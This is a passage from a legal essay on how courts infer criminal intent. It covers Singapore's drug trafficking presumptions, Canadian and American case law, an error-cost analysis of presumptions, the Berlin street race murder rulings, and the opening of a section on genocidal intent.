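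In other cases judges have guessed what a jury would have done. Lord Dilhorne thought that any reasonable jury would have convicted Hyam under the ordinary direction, which did not mention probability, and Lord Bridge agreed with him in *Moloney*. In *Woollin*, the Court of Appeal was confident that the jury would have reached the same verdict if the judge had said "a virtual certainty" throughout, but the House of Lords was not confident of this and quashed the conviction. Judges who had read the same record disagreed about whether the wording mattered, which is a reason not to put much weight on such guesses.

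American appeal courts have to make the same guess whenever a trial judge has given an unconstitutional instruction, because they can uphold a conviction if the error was harmless. After *Sandstrom*, the Montana Supreme Court decided that the error in that case was not harmless and ordered a new trial. The Wisconsin note read *Sandstrom* as implying that such errors could never be harmless. The US Supreme Court rejected this view in *Rose v. Clark* (1986), reasoning that in many cases the facts the jury must have found leave no rational doubt about intent. That is plausible for a killer who takes aim and fires several times at close range, but much less so for Franklin, whose only real defence was that he did not mean to fire. The Court held that the error in his case was not harmless.

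## Drug quantities and presumed intent to supply

The maxim about natural consequences covers every kind of act. Legislatures can also write much narrower presumptions, and in drug law they often tie them to a weight. Possessing heroin is usually a crime whatever the person meant to do with it, but most countries punish him far more severely if he meant to sell it or pass it on. Dealers seldom admit this, and the heroin's appearance doesn't show who will use it, but the police can weigh it. Under a quantity threshold, a court must presume that anyone who had more than a set weight meant to supply the drug, usually unless he proves otherwise.

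### Singapore's thresholds

Singapore's Misuse of Drugs Act 1973 sets a threshold for each of the main illegal drugs. The thresholds are 2 grams for heroin (which the Act calls diamorphine), 3 grams for cocaine, 15 grams for cannabis and 25 grams for methamphetamine. Under section 17, anyone who had more than the threshold amount of a drug "is presumed to have had that drug in possession for the purpose of trafficking". To rebut the presumption, he must prove on the balance of probabilities that he had the drug for some other purpose, as a five-judge Singapore Court of Appeal confirmed in *Jumaat bin Mohamed Sayed and others v Attorney-General* (2025).

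For heroin, only the weight of the pure drug counts, and the holder cannot see it. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Muhammad Izwan bin Borhan v PP* (2025), the accused had five packets containing almost two kilograms of powder, of which only 26.19 grams, or about 1.3%, was heroin. At that strength, 2 grams of heroin is about 150 grams of powder. Izwan was also well over a second threshold of 15 grams, above which trafficking in heroin generally carries a mandatory death sentence.

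Under two other presumptions in the Act, if someone has the key to a flat containing drugs, the court must presume that he possesses them, and then that he knows what they are. The prosecution may use these two presumptions in sequence, but the courts require it to prove possession and knowledge without them before it can use section 17 to presume the purpose. Singapore's prosecutors therefore cannot presume every step from the outward act to the intent, as Georgia's could in theory.

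Ho (2025), in *Revisiting the Constitutionality of Presumptions in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1973*, explains how section 17 differs from an ordinary inference. An inference gives a judge a reason to believe something. If a man is found with recently stolen goods and cannot explain them, a judge may believe he is the thief, but will stop believing it on learning that he is a shopkeeper and the goods are one marked dollar in his till. A presumption of law gives the judge a reason to act as if something were true, whether or not he believes it. If an accused shows only a 30% chance that the heroin was for his own use, the judge must convict him of trafficking despite a reasonable doubt.

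The Privy Council in London, then Singapore's final court of appeal, upheld the trafficking presumption in *Ong Ah Chuan v Public Prosecutor* in 1980. Lord Diplock pointed out that possessing the drug was already a crime, so nobody with a wholly innocent purpose was at risk. He thought it fair to ask the accused to prove his purpose, because the accused knew it best. The thresholds were many times the daily dose of a typical heroin addict in Singapore, so common sense suggested that anyone moving that much probably meant to supply it. An addict who took far more than others could still rebut the presumption.

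The appeal to common sense is strongest for very large quantities, where the presumption is least needed. Diplock accepted that a court would infer trafficking from such quantities without any statute, if the accused had no plausible explanation, and the defendants in *Ong Ah Chuan* had 100 and 600 times the statutory minimum. The presumption mostly changes the result for people who are not far above the threshold, or who have some evidence of personal use but not enough to rebut it. Some of them may be addicts who bought several weeks' supply at once because it was cheaper, but the only addicts Diplock considered were those who take unusually large doses.

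In *Jumaat*, four prisoners sentenced to death challenged the presumptions of possession and knowledge, arguing that an accused should be able to rebut them by raising a reasonable doubt. Their counsel argued that a fact only the accused knows may still be very hard for him to prove. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed but thought this irrelevant, since he is still better placed to prove it than the prosecution. Counsel also pointed out that every accused knows his own intent best, yet the prosecution has to prove intent for most crimes. The court replied that the presumptions exist because Parliament chose to be especially tough on drugs, and that a lighter burden on the accused would make them less effective. This second answer is more revealing, because if the presumptions help enforcement, they must produce some convictions that the evidence alone would not support.

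A user who wants to rebut the section 17 presumption needs evidence of how much he takes and how long his supply was meant to last, which is harder to produce because buyers of illegal drugs do not get receipts. In *A Steven s/o Paul Raj v Public Prosecutor* (2022), the accused admitted having the heroin and knowing what it was, but said it was for his own use. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, according to a summary by Legal Wires. The case summary *Muhammed Izwan Bin Borhan v PUBLIC PROSECUTOR* describes how Izwan also tried to rebut the presumption and lost. According to Legal Wires, the Singapore High Court ruled in March 2026, in *Abdullah bin Mohammad Kunhi v Public Prosecutor* (2026), that the presumption can cover attempts to possess drugs for trafficking. A court may therefore have to presume the purpose of someone who never obtained the drugs.

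### *Oakes* and the missing threshold

Diplock said he would have had no constitutional objection to a broader presumption than Singapore's, one that applied to any measurable quantity. He gave the example of Canada's Narcotic Control Act, which had no threshold. Six years later, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the Canadian presumption in *R. v. Oakes* (1986).

Police in Ontario had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. He said the oil was for himself and the money came from a workers' compensation payment. The prosecution charged him with possession for the purpose of trafficking, which carried up to life imprisonment. Under section 8 of the Act, the prosecution first had to prove possession. If it did, the court had to convict the accused of the more serious offence unless he proved that he had not meant to traffic.

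The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees the presumption of innocence. In *Oakes*, the court held that a law violates this guarantee if it makes an accused disprove an important element of the offence. This applies even if the accused only has to disprove it on the balance of probabilities, because a judge might still have to convict despite a reasonable doubt. A rational connection between possession and trafficking does not prevent the violation either, since one fact can be evidence of another without proving it beyond a reasonable doubt.

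But the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them. Chief Justice Dickson accepted that reducing drug trafficking was an important enough aim. The limit also had to be rationally connected to that aim, and section 8 was not. The court held in *Oakes* that having a "small or negligible quantity" of a drug "does not support the inference of trafficking". LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, reports that Oakes was convicted of simple possession and acquitted of trafficking.

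*Oakes* leaves open whether a threshold could have made the presumption constitutional. A rule that began at, say, 100 grams of hashish oil would have met the objection about small quantities. But it would still have made the accused disprove an element of the crime, and the government would have had to explain why requiring him only to produce some evidence was not enough. Singapore's threshold resolves the Canadian court's objection about rationality, but not the one about the burden of proof. The Singapore court gave foreign constitutional rulings little weight, and Singapore's constitution does not mention the presumption of innocence.

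### The American test

American courts ask how likely the presumed fact is, given the proved fact. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal presumption is invalid unless one can say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved fact. Leary had marijuana in his car, and the presumption that he knew it was illegally imported failed this test, even though the Court found that most marijuana in the country came from Mexico.

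The Court applied the test to two drugs in *Turner v. United States* (1970). James Turner had 275 small bags of heroin and a packet of cocaine, and a statute allowed the jury to infer from possession alone that he knew the drugs had been smuggled into the country. The Court upheld the inference for heroin because practically none was made in the United States, and anyone dealing in it would learn this unless he took care not to. The Court rejected the inference for cocaine because American companies lawfully produced much more than smugglers brought in, and thieves stole some of the lawful supply.

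The Court in *Turner* also inferred purpose from quantity, without a statutory threshold. It thought Turner's 275 bags of heroin showed that he was distributing the drug. He also had about 15 grams of powder containing only 5% cocaine, an amount the Court thought consistent with personal use. Singapore's thresholds would have led to the same two conclusions, since he had roughly 7 grams of pure heroin and less than 1 gram of pure cocaine.

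Under *Ulster County*, the handgun case, scales in the accused's kitchen and cash under his bed can help justify letting jurors infer intent to supply from 5 grams of heroin. That evidence cannot justify requiring jurors to presume intent, because the validity of a mandatory presumption depends on what proportion of all people with that much heroin are dealers.

The presumption in Section 17 is mandatory and shifts the burden of proof. Under *Sandstrom*, an American court could not use such a presumption to establish an element of a crime, however accurate it was. American prosecutors can still ask a jury to infer intent to supply from a large quantity of drugs, and they often call an expert witness to explain what such a quantity usually means.

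### What most couriers know

The U.S. Supreme Court considered testimony from an expert of this kind in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Delilah Diaz had driven from Mexico to the US border with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in a car. She said that the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she did not know about the drugs, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Diaz v. United States* (2024). The prosecution had to prove that she knew, so it called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, who testified that most couriers know they are carrying drugs, because cartels rarely trust large quantities to people who do not. He acknowledged that some organisations did use unknowing couriers, according to Quimbee's case brief, *Diaz v. United States*.

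Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) bars an expert in a criminal trial from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. The Court held, six to three, that Flood had not done this. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a statement about *all* couriers would have included Diaz, but because Flood described only *most* couriers, the jury still had to decide whether Diaz was one of those who knew.

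Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought that this distinction defeated the purpose of the rule. Flood's testimony was relevant only because it made it more probable that Diaz knew, so he considered it testimony about her state of mind. A prosecutor could now call an expert to say what most people like the defendant think, then ask the jury to find that she was like most people. *If You Most Know, You Know*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, notes that the majority's reading also lets defendants call experts about groups they belong to. Neither the majority nor the dissent settled whether other rules of evidence might keep such testimony out.

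Thomas's distinction makes sense as a reading of the word "about", but it does little to limit how strongly the testimony counts against the accused. "Most" could mean 55% of couriers, in which case the testimony adds almost nothing, or 99%, in which case a jury that believes it has very little left to decide. Still, Flood's generalisation was only evidence, so Diaz's lawyers could question him about the exceptions and the jury could reject what he said. In Singapore, a person possessing more than the threshold quantity of a drug cannot ask the judge to reject section 17 because its generalisation is too weak, and can only try to prove that he is an exception to it.

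### Judging a person as one of a class

Fixed thresholds have practical advantages. People can know them in advance. A Singapore minister told Parliament in 1993 that trafficking syndicates knew about the 15-gram threshold before they took the risk. However, a dealer who knows the threshold can also carry slightly less. Thresholds also make proof easier, because a laboratory can measure the drug, whereas proving a purpose may require long surveillance or witnesses from abroad. A threshold also treats everyone with the same amount alike. A judge who decides freely may believe a well-dressed student and disbelieve an unemployed man who carried the same amount, and people make many other errors when they judge single cases.

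Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, defended rules of this kind in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that a generalisation can be sound without being true in every case. An airline may reasonably make all its pilots retire at a certain age, even though some older pilots fly better than younger ones. Such a rule will be wrong about some people, because it stops officials from considering facts that might show them to be exceptions. Schauer thought these errors were worth accepting if officials who considered everything would make more mistakes, or worse ones. He also argued that all evidence about individuals depends on generalisations. Eyewitness testimony, for example, has value only because people who see things in similar conditions are usually right about them.

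Many people still think it unfair to convict someone because of what others like him do. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. If the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random, the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%. Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely than not, yet hardly anyone thinks this man should lose. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in 1986 that the figure is the wrong kind of evidence because it has no causal connection with what this man did. If a witness saw him climb the fence and testifies to it, there is such a connection, because his climbing the fence led to the testimony.

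Drug weight meets Thomson's test fairly well. A dealer has a lot of heroin because he means to sell it, and if he had bought only for himself he would probably have had less. Flood's statement about most couriers meets the test less well, since what Diaz knew did not cause other couriers to know. But the size of her load could be evidence about her if cartels choose couriers who know what they are carrying for loads that large.

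The objection is stronger against a presumption's effect on the other evidence. Suppose a man has 5 grams of pure heroin, a long medical record of addiction, no scales, no list of customers and no unexplained cash. Under open proof, this evidence about him could easily leave a reasonable doubt, but under section 17 it helps him only if it makes personal use more likely than not. Schauer could reply that judges may also misread medical records and scales. The comparison then depends on how many errors each rule produces and how serious each kind is.

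### Counting the errors

In an invented example, police find 1,000 people with more than the threshold weight, of whom 850 are dealers and 150 are users who bought only for themselves. Under open proof, courts convict 600 of the dealers and wrongly convict 10 of the users of dealing. Under a presumption that the accused has to disprove, they convict all 850 dealers and the 100 users who fail to rebut it.

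The presumption therefore convicts 250 more dealers and 90 more users, or about 2.8 extra dealers for each extra person who is innocent of dealing. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse it is to convict a user of dealing than to acquit a dealer. Call this ratio *r*, and count each acquitted dealer as a cost of 1:

cost of open proof = 250 + 10*r*

cost of the presumption = 100*r*

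The presumption does less harm if 100*r* is smaller than 250 + 10*r*, which is true when *r* is below 250/90, or about 2.8. Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad should prefer the presumption. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Anyone who takes his ratio literally should prefer open proof, because the harm is then 350 under open proof and 1,000 under the presumption.

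A lighter presumption, like the one the prisoners in *Jumaat* wanted, might do better than either. Suppose the accused only has to raise a reasonable doubt, and courts then convict 780 dealers and 40 users. The weighted total of errors is 70 + 40*r*.

| Rule | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open proof | 260 | 270 | 300 | 350 |
| Accused must raise a reasonable doubt | 110 | 150 | 270 | 470 |
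| Accused must disprove intent to supply | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the full presumption produces the smallest loss only if *r* is below about 1.2, and open proof does so only if *r* is above 6.

The full presumption adds 340 convictions to those open proof would produce, and only 250 of them, or 74%, are correct. A defender might cite the higher figure for all its convictions, 850 correct out of 950, or 89%, but that includes 600 dealers whom open proof would have convicted anyway. A court that would not convict one person on a probability of 74% needs some further reason to accept a rule that convicts 340 people on it. Cheaper trials or fewer people taking up dealing might be such a reason, but the example leaves both out.

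The right value of *r* also depends on the sentence. The users in the example are guilty of possession, so the harm of wrongly convicting them of dealing is the difference between the punishments for the two crimes. That may be a year or two in prison, but for someone in Singapore with 16 grams of pure heroin, it may be the difference between prison and execution. Probably fewer people have that much heroin only for their own use, but each wrongful conviction is far worse.

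In practice, nobody knows how many of the 1,000 are dealers. A government checking its threshold would probably look at convictions, but the presumption affects those too. In the example, the records would show 950 dealers among the 1,000 people above the threshold, 100 more than there actually were.

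## Intent to kill inferred from a dangerous act: the Berlin street race

Much older laws on killing inferred intent from the weapon, as drug thresholds infer it from weight. Chapter 35 of the Book of Numbers, in the Hebrew Bible, calls a man a murderer if he strikes someone dead with an iron object, or with a stone or wooden one capable of killing, with no inquiry into what he had in mind (verses 16 to 18). If he killed with a shove, a thrown object or his fist, verses 20 and 21 require hatred, enmity or an ambush. Even the fixed rule for stones has an exception. Someone who drops a stone on a person he has not seen, and who was not his enemy, may take refuge from the victim's family.

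Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century jurist who gave his name to one of the four main Sunni schools of law, judged whether a killing was intentional by the instrument used. It was intentional if the killer used a weapon, or something else that cuts the body as a weapon does, such as sharpened wood. The victim's family could then demand his death. If he used a heavy club or a rock, the killing was quasi-intentional, and the family could claim only compensation. Jurists of his school explained that intent is hidden, so a judge needs an outward sign of it. His pupils Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani thought that the use of any instrument that normally kills was a good enough sign. Their rule corrects an obvious error in Abu Hanifa's, which spared the life of a man who crushed a sleeper's skull with a boulder, even though such a man presumably means to kill. But the wider rule also exposes more people to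 execution who meant only to injure.

Under the Bavarian Criminal Code of 1813, drafted by Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach, a court that had established an unlawful act had to presume that the person acted with unlawful intent, unless the particular circumstances made the opposite certain or probable. Mere doubt was not enough to rebut the presumption. It applied both to forging banknotes, which people hardly ever do by accident, and to starting fires, which they often do by accident. Bavaria replaced the code in 1861, and German law has no such presumption today. Under section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the trial court evaluates the evidence freely. In cases of killing, though, the danger of the act is still essential evidence of intent, and a street race in Berlin in 2016 raised the question of how much a court may infer from it.

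### Accepting a death

In German law, an offender can intend a death that he neither aims at nor regards as certain. The lowest form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, has a knowledge element and a will element. The offender must recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result of what he is doing. He must also approve of the death, or at least resign himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if he would rather it did not happen. If he sees the same possibility but seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that nobody will die, he is only consciously negligent.

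English courts, which require foresight of a virtual certainty, would treat many of these offenders as reckless. German law has no such middle category, so the sentence depends heavily on the will element. An intentional killing is murder, with a mandatory life sentence, if the killer acted treacherously, had base motives or met another statutory condition. Negligent killing carries a maximum sentence of five years.

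For about thirty years Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), assumed that people have a much stronger inhibition against killing than against endangering or injuring someone. A trial court therefore had to consider that a man who knowingly did something very dangerous might still have trusted that nobody would die. The assumption is plausible as a generalisation, and it favours the accused. But it applies to everyone, so it cannot help a court distinguish one attacker from another, and a court could cite it instead of examining the evidence.

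The BGH restricted the inhibition theory in a stabbing case in 2012. According to a case summary by TU Dresden, the accused ran at his victim from behind, told him to die and drove a knife into his back so hard that it cut through a rib and entered the lung. The victim survived. The trial court was not convinced that the attacker had accepted the victim's death, and it mentioned the high inhibition against killing. The BGH (2012) set the judgment aside and read the theory as only a reminder that courts must evaluate all the evidence. Heghmanns (2012), in *Bedingter Tötungsvorsatz*, welcomed the decision for ending three decades of mistaken practice.

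The BGH did not adopt the opposite presumption either. A few weeks earlier, another of its panels had ruled in BGH (2012) that a trial court may infer intent to kill from the danger of an act only if it considers every circumstance that could cast doubt on the inference. The panel gave particular attention to spontaneous acts committed in a state of high emotion.

### The race and the first verdict

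At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two drivers, whom the judgments call H. and N., stopped side by side at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street in Berlin. They knew each other slightly. N. had a passenger and a much more powerful car, and he won two sprints of about 300 metres from one red light to the next. H. then drove through a red light to draw him into a longer race. N., annoyed that H. would not accept defeat, went after him, and they raced for about 1.6 kilometres.

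After a long bend, the road ran straight towards a junction. Both men saw from about 250 metres away that their light was red. Buildings hid the side street. H., who was behind, could still have stopped, but he pressed the accelerator to the floor. At the speeds the court found, he would have reached the junction about six seconds later. He was driving at 160 to 170 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when he hit an off-road vehicle that had entered from the right on a green light. The vehicle flew about 25 metres, and its driver died at the scene. H. had a bleeding cut on his head and N. had a sore arm. N.'s passenger had more serious injuries, including a damaged lung.

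In February 2017 the Berlin Regional Court sentenced both men to life imprisonment for murder. While the police were still investigating, parts of the press and some politicians had demanded draconian punishment, assuming this was an organised race with invited spectators. The court rejected that assumption and described a spontaneous act by two speeding drivers (LG Berlin, 2017). Momsen (2018), in *Voluntatives Vorsatzelement und psychologisches Schuldmoment*, thought the racing cases showed how easily others can use criminal law. He argued that racers are statistically a small danger, and that people in politics, the press and law enforcement had portrayed them as a grotesque threat.

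### Why the first convictions failed

The BGH (2018) quashed both convictions, partly because of the timing of the intent. The trial court had found that the men accepted other people's deaths "at the latest now", as they entered the junction, but also that by then they could no longer avoid a crash. An offender must have the intent while he is still doing something that causes the death, or failing to do something that would prevent it. If H. accepted a death only when it was too late to brake, his acceptance made no legal difference.

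The BGH also criticised how the trial court treated the danger to the drivers themselves. If a driver knows that a crash could badly injure him, this is some evidence that he trusted there would be no crash. The trial court gave this no weight because it believed that drivers of such cars feel protected "as in a tank or in a castle" and ignore any risk to themselves. The BGH replied that there is no such rule of experience and that nothing showed these two drivers felt that way. The trial court had also contradicted itself by finding that N. felt safe in his car but that both men accepted possibly fatal injuries to the passenger sitting next to him.

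The BGH also held that a court may not decide that "racers" as a class intend to kill, or that they do not. It must assess the whole case, including the driver's personality, his state of mind at the time, his motive and exactly what he did. The danger of the act is an essential indicator of both elements of intent, but it is never the only one. This follows from the definition of *dolus eventualis*. A court that looks only at the danger cannot distinguish a driver who recognises it and resigns himself to a death from one who recognises it but seriously trusts that no one will die.

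On the same day, the BGH decided two other cases about dangerous driving. *Der Frankfurter Raser* (Safferling, 2018) describes one, in which a man had fastened his seat belt behind his back and was driving a rented BMW at about 142 km/h where the limit was 70. After a fatal crash, the trial court in Frankfurt convicted him only of negligent killing. The BGH quashed that judgment as well, because the trial court had not properly justified its finding that he lacked intent. In the other case, a motorcyclist in Bremen had killed a pedestrian who was crossing on a red light, and the BGH let a conviction for negligent killing stand. A collision is more dangerous for a motorcyclist than for someone inside a car, so the danger to himself is stronger evidence that he trusted there would be no collision.

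### The retrial and the split result

In March 2019 a different chamber of the Berlin court again convicted both men of murder. This time the BGH (2020) upheld H.'s conviction and quashed N.'s.

The retrial court had found that H. had intent to kill at the end of the bend, when he could still brake. It had good evidence of what he knew. H. had told a traffic psychologist that he avoided running the red light at that junction by day but took the risk at night. He knew the area and had just passed a taxi waiting at a light, so he knew there was still traffic. He also knew that he could not see into the side street and would see a crossing car too late to react.

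The will element was harder to establish, and the court considered several circumstances that might have shown that H. trusted there would be no fatal crash:

- **Danger to himself.** The court looked at the particular crash that H. had thought possible, in which the front of his car hit the side of a crossing car. The people in the other car would probably die, but H., with a modern car and an airbag, expected only minor injuries.
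- **His seat belt.** H. was not wearing one. The court did not take this as a sign that he trusted there would be no crash, because he never wore one, despite earlier accidents and a deliberately risky style of driving. It concluded that he felt very safe in his car.
- **His motive.** H. wanted to win and enjoy the feeling of superiority. A crash would lose him the race, which suggests that he counted on avoiding one. The court thought instead that he wanted victory so badly that he was indifferent to the other results he foresaw.
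- **His opinion of his driving.** H. believed that he could see for kilometres at night and could always stop or swerve in time. The court dismissed this as narcissistic self-aggrandisement that fell short of a serious mental disorder.
- **His earlier races.** H. had sped and run red lights before without hurting anyone else. The court thought this irrelevant, because this time he was driving up to 100 km/h faster.

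The BGH added that a driver may resign himself to one kind of crash, such as hitting a pedestrian, while trusting that he will avoid one far more dangerous to him, such as hitting a lorry. If the crash he resigned himself to is the one that happens, it makes no difference that he did not accept the other. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a very detailed account of what H. was thinking during about six seconds.

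The seat belt also shows how little a single circumstance may prove. H. never wore one, so he would have been without it that night whether he accepted a fatal crash or trusted that there would be none. The unworn belt therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. His habit is better evidence of how safe he usually felt in a car. The first trial court had reached much the same conclusion about all drivers of powerful cars, but the retrial court based its conclusion on evidence about H.

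The BGH found the trial court's reason for dismissing H.'s overconfidence legally questionable, because a state of mind can affect whether someone trusts in a good outcome even if it is not a serious disorder. But the BGH thought the mistake had not harmed H. He knew that he could not react to a car from the side street, so he had no basis for trusting that his skill would prevent a crash.

The BGH upheld the verdict without saying that it would have reached the same one. On appeal it looks only for legal errors, such as gaps or contradictions in the reasoning. If it finds none, it must accept the trial court's conclusion, even if a different one would have been more natural. Another trial court could therefore have convicted H. of negligent killing on the same evidence, and the BGH could have upheld that verdict too. This is a drawback of case-by-case inference, especially when the choice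 is between life imprisonment and a maximum of five years.

N. had driven through the same red light at about 140 km/h, but his car did not hit the victim. To convict him of murdering the victim, the trial court had to find that he and H. had jointly decided to kill. The BGH pointed out that an agreement to race is not an agreement to kill, and considered it far-fetched that the two men had silently extended their agreement in the last few seconds. About 90 metres before the junction, N. had briefly taken his foot off the accelerator because he saw the danger, then pressed it down again. This may be evidence that he accepted the risk of causing a fatal crash himself. But by then H. may have been unable to stop, in which case N. could no longer influence the crash that killed the victim. At a third trial in 2021, the Berlin court convicted N. of attempted murder and sentenced him to 13 years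 in prison.

### The constitutional complaint

H. complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the judges had in effect inferred his intent from the danger of his driving alone. They had called the risk of a fatal crash obvious, but he objected that what seems obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious to the driver. If great danger were enough to prove intent, he argued, almost everyone who deliberately put a life at risk on the road would count as intending to kill. H. also thought that the courts had stretched the concept of intent because the public considered the maximum sentence for negligent killing too low.

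In December 2022 the court declined to take up the complaint (BVerfG, 2022). It answered that the trial court had not relied on danger alone, but had also considered H.'s personality, motive, attitude to driving and opinion of his own skill, with the help of a traffic psychologist and a psychiatrist. The danger of the act could be evidence of both knowledge and will without merging the two elements. The court also saw no contradiction between wanting to win and accepting a crash, because someone can take a risk to reach a goal while accepting that the risk may materialise and that he may then miss the goal.

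The first answer is convincing only if the other circumstances could have changed the result. In H.'s case, the court discounted each circumstance in his favour, largely because the danger was so great. But the BGH does sometimes enforce the requirement. In BGH (2021), it quashed a Dortmund judgment because the trial court had inferred intent too quickly from the danger of the act.

### Is acceptance a fact?

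H. also accused the courts of adopting a theory under which an offender has intent if he takes a risk that a rational person would take only if he wanted the harm. He objected that courts applying this theory judge an imaginary rational person instead of the accused. His objection is part of a long dispute among German criminal lawyers about whether the will element of intent is a psychological fact.

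In a 1989 essay, Winfried Hassemer, a legal scholar who later became a judge of the Constitutional Court, described intent as a decision in favour of the harm. A court has to infer this decision from outward indicators. Some concern how dangerous the situation was, others whether the offender perceived the danger, and others whether he decided in favour of it. Evidence of one does not establish the next. A loaded gun is dangerous, but the man holding it may think it is empty, and even if he knows it is loaded, he may trust that it will not go off. The BGH's overall assessment follows much the same pattern.

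Italy's Court of Cassation listed such indicators in 2014, in a case about a fire that killed seven workers at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in December 2007. The company had planned to close the plant, and Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of its Italian subsidiary, had put off spending on fire safety there. The trial court convicted him of intentional homicide on the basis of *dolus eventualis*. The appeal court reduced this to conscious negligence, and the Court of Cassation agreed. It held that *dolus eventualis* requires a decision to accept the particular harm for the sake of a goal. The table compares the court's indicators with the evidence about H.

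| Italian indicator | Evidence about H. |
|---|---|
| How far he departed from the required standard | At least 160 km/h where the limit was 50, through a red light |
| His personality and past experience | He based his self-esteem on his driving, and had written off a car in 2010 |
| How long the conduct lasted and whether he repeated it | About six seconds after the bend, but he had raced before |
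| What he did afterwards | The BGH did not rely on this |
| His purpose, and whether the harm is compatible with it | He wanted to win, and a crash would lose the race |
| How probable the harm was | No figure for a crash, but in a crash death was very likely |
| What the harm would cost him | He expected minor injuries |
| Whether the setting was lawful | It was an illegal race |
| Whether he would have acted if he had been certain of the harm | The BGH did not ask this |

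The last indicator comes from the German jurist Reinhard Frank and points towards negligence. If H. had known that he would hit a car, he would almost certainly have braked, since he could not win by crashing. The same is probably true of Espenhahn, because a fatal fire was also a disaster for the company. But intent under German law depends on whether the offender resigned himself to a possibility, and people often accept as a risk what they would refuse as a certainty. Frank's question therefore sets a higher standard than the BGH's definition. The indicators also have no set weights, so two careful judges can consider all of them and disagree.

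Ingeborg Puppe, who reviewed the BGH's three driving judgments in *Rasen im Straßenverkehr und Tötungsvorsatz* (2018), has argued since the early 1990s that courts should stop looking for inner acceptance of the result. In her view, someone intends a result if he knowingly creates an "intent danger", one so great that a rational person would create it only if he accepted the result. She has also described it as a danger that would be a suitable method of causing the result. The offender must know about the danger, but whether it is great enough is a legal question to which his private hopes are irrelevant.

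There are good arguments for this view. The BGH says that an offender can accept a death he did not want, so acceptance cannot mean that he felt any approval. Looking for acceptance also favours people who are good at not thinking about what they might do to others. The BGH sometimes reasons much as Puppe does. It held that H. had no basis for trusting in his skill, because he knew he could not react in time. He could still trust in luck, but the definition excludes this by requiring trust to be serious and not merely vague. To decide whether trust was serious, a judge has to evaluate the offender's reasons as well as establish what he felt. In a later murder case, the BGH said that courts must assess the danger of an act from the circumstances the offender knew, which is also where Puppe's test begins.

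### Presumption or redefinition

On Puppe's view, intent means knowingly creating a great enough danger, so her test is not a presumption, though it resembles one because it requires no further proof. The difference would matter if a recording of H.'s thoughts showed that he sincerely trusted that no car would come. Under a rebuttable presumption, the recording would disprove intent. Under a conclusive presumption, the court would have to ignore it and attribute to H. an acceptance that he did not have. Puppe would also consider the recording irrelevant, but on her view the court would make no mistake about H. if the danger he knew about was great enough.

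Puppe's test therefore redefines intent rather than presuming it. It is much less harsh than the House of Lords' rule in *Smith*, because the prosecution must still prove what the accused himself knew. A study finding that most street racers sincerely trust in a good outcome would be a strong objection to a rule that presumes acceptance, but it would not show that Puppe's definition is wrong. The better objection to her definition is that someone who seriously trusts that nobody will die may deserve less punishment than someone who resigns himself to a death, even if both take the same risk.

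The definition also requires a way of deciding how much danger is enough, which is difficult in the Berlin case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car crosses the junction every 20 seconds on average, and that H. hits one only if it is in his path during one particular second. His chance of a crash is then about 1 in 20. If four out of five such crashes kill someone, the chance of a death is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. On the version of Puppe's test based on whether the act is a suitable method of killing, H. might lack intent, because nobody who wanted to kill would think this method suitable. On the other version, one could argue that H. has intent, because no rational person would take a 4% chance of killing someone to win a street race unless he accepted the death. H.'s complaint assumed that the theory counted against him, but whether it does depends on which version a court uses.

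In 2017, the German parliament made illegal racing a separate crime, too late to apply to this case. A driver who endangers others in such a race and thereby causes a death can receive up to ten years in prison, and the prosecution does not have to prove that he accepted the death. The law does not change the definition of intent, but it gives courts an alternative to a murder conviction when they consider five years too lenient.

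## Genocidal intent inferred from a pattern of conduct

The judges in the Berlin case had to decide what one driver was thinking during about six seconds, whereas judges in a genocide case may have to infer a single intent from months of killing, burning and expulsion by thousands of people, most of whom nobody can identify.

Genocidal intent is also far more specific than *dolus eventualis*. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five acts, including killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group and preventing births within it. They count as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group as such, "in whole or in part". Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* distinguishes this specific intent from the general intent to commit the act. Suppose a soldier kills ten villagers because of their religion, to frighten the others into leaving. He intends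 to kill the villagers but not to destroy the group, so the killings may be a crime against humanity but are not genocide.

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, thought that trying to destroy a people was a separate wrong from murdering its members. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, contrasts him with Hersch Lauterpacht, who assisted the British prosecutors at Nuremberg and wanted the law to protect people as individuals. Whether a massacre is genocide depends on the intent behind it. Governments rarely put an intent to destroy a group in writing, so courts usually infer it from what many people did.

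### What the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals weighed

Jean-Paul Akayesu was the mayor of Taba, a Rwandan commune where attackers killed at least 2,000 Tutsi in 1994. In 1998, the UN tribunal for Rwanda made him the first person whom an international court convicted of genocide. Without a confession, the judges in *Akayesu* said, they could infer intent from "presumptions of fact", by which they meant permissive inferences. They listed several circumstances that could support one:

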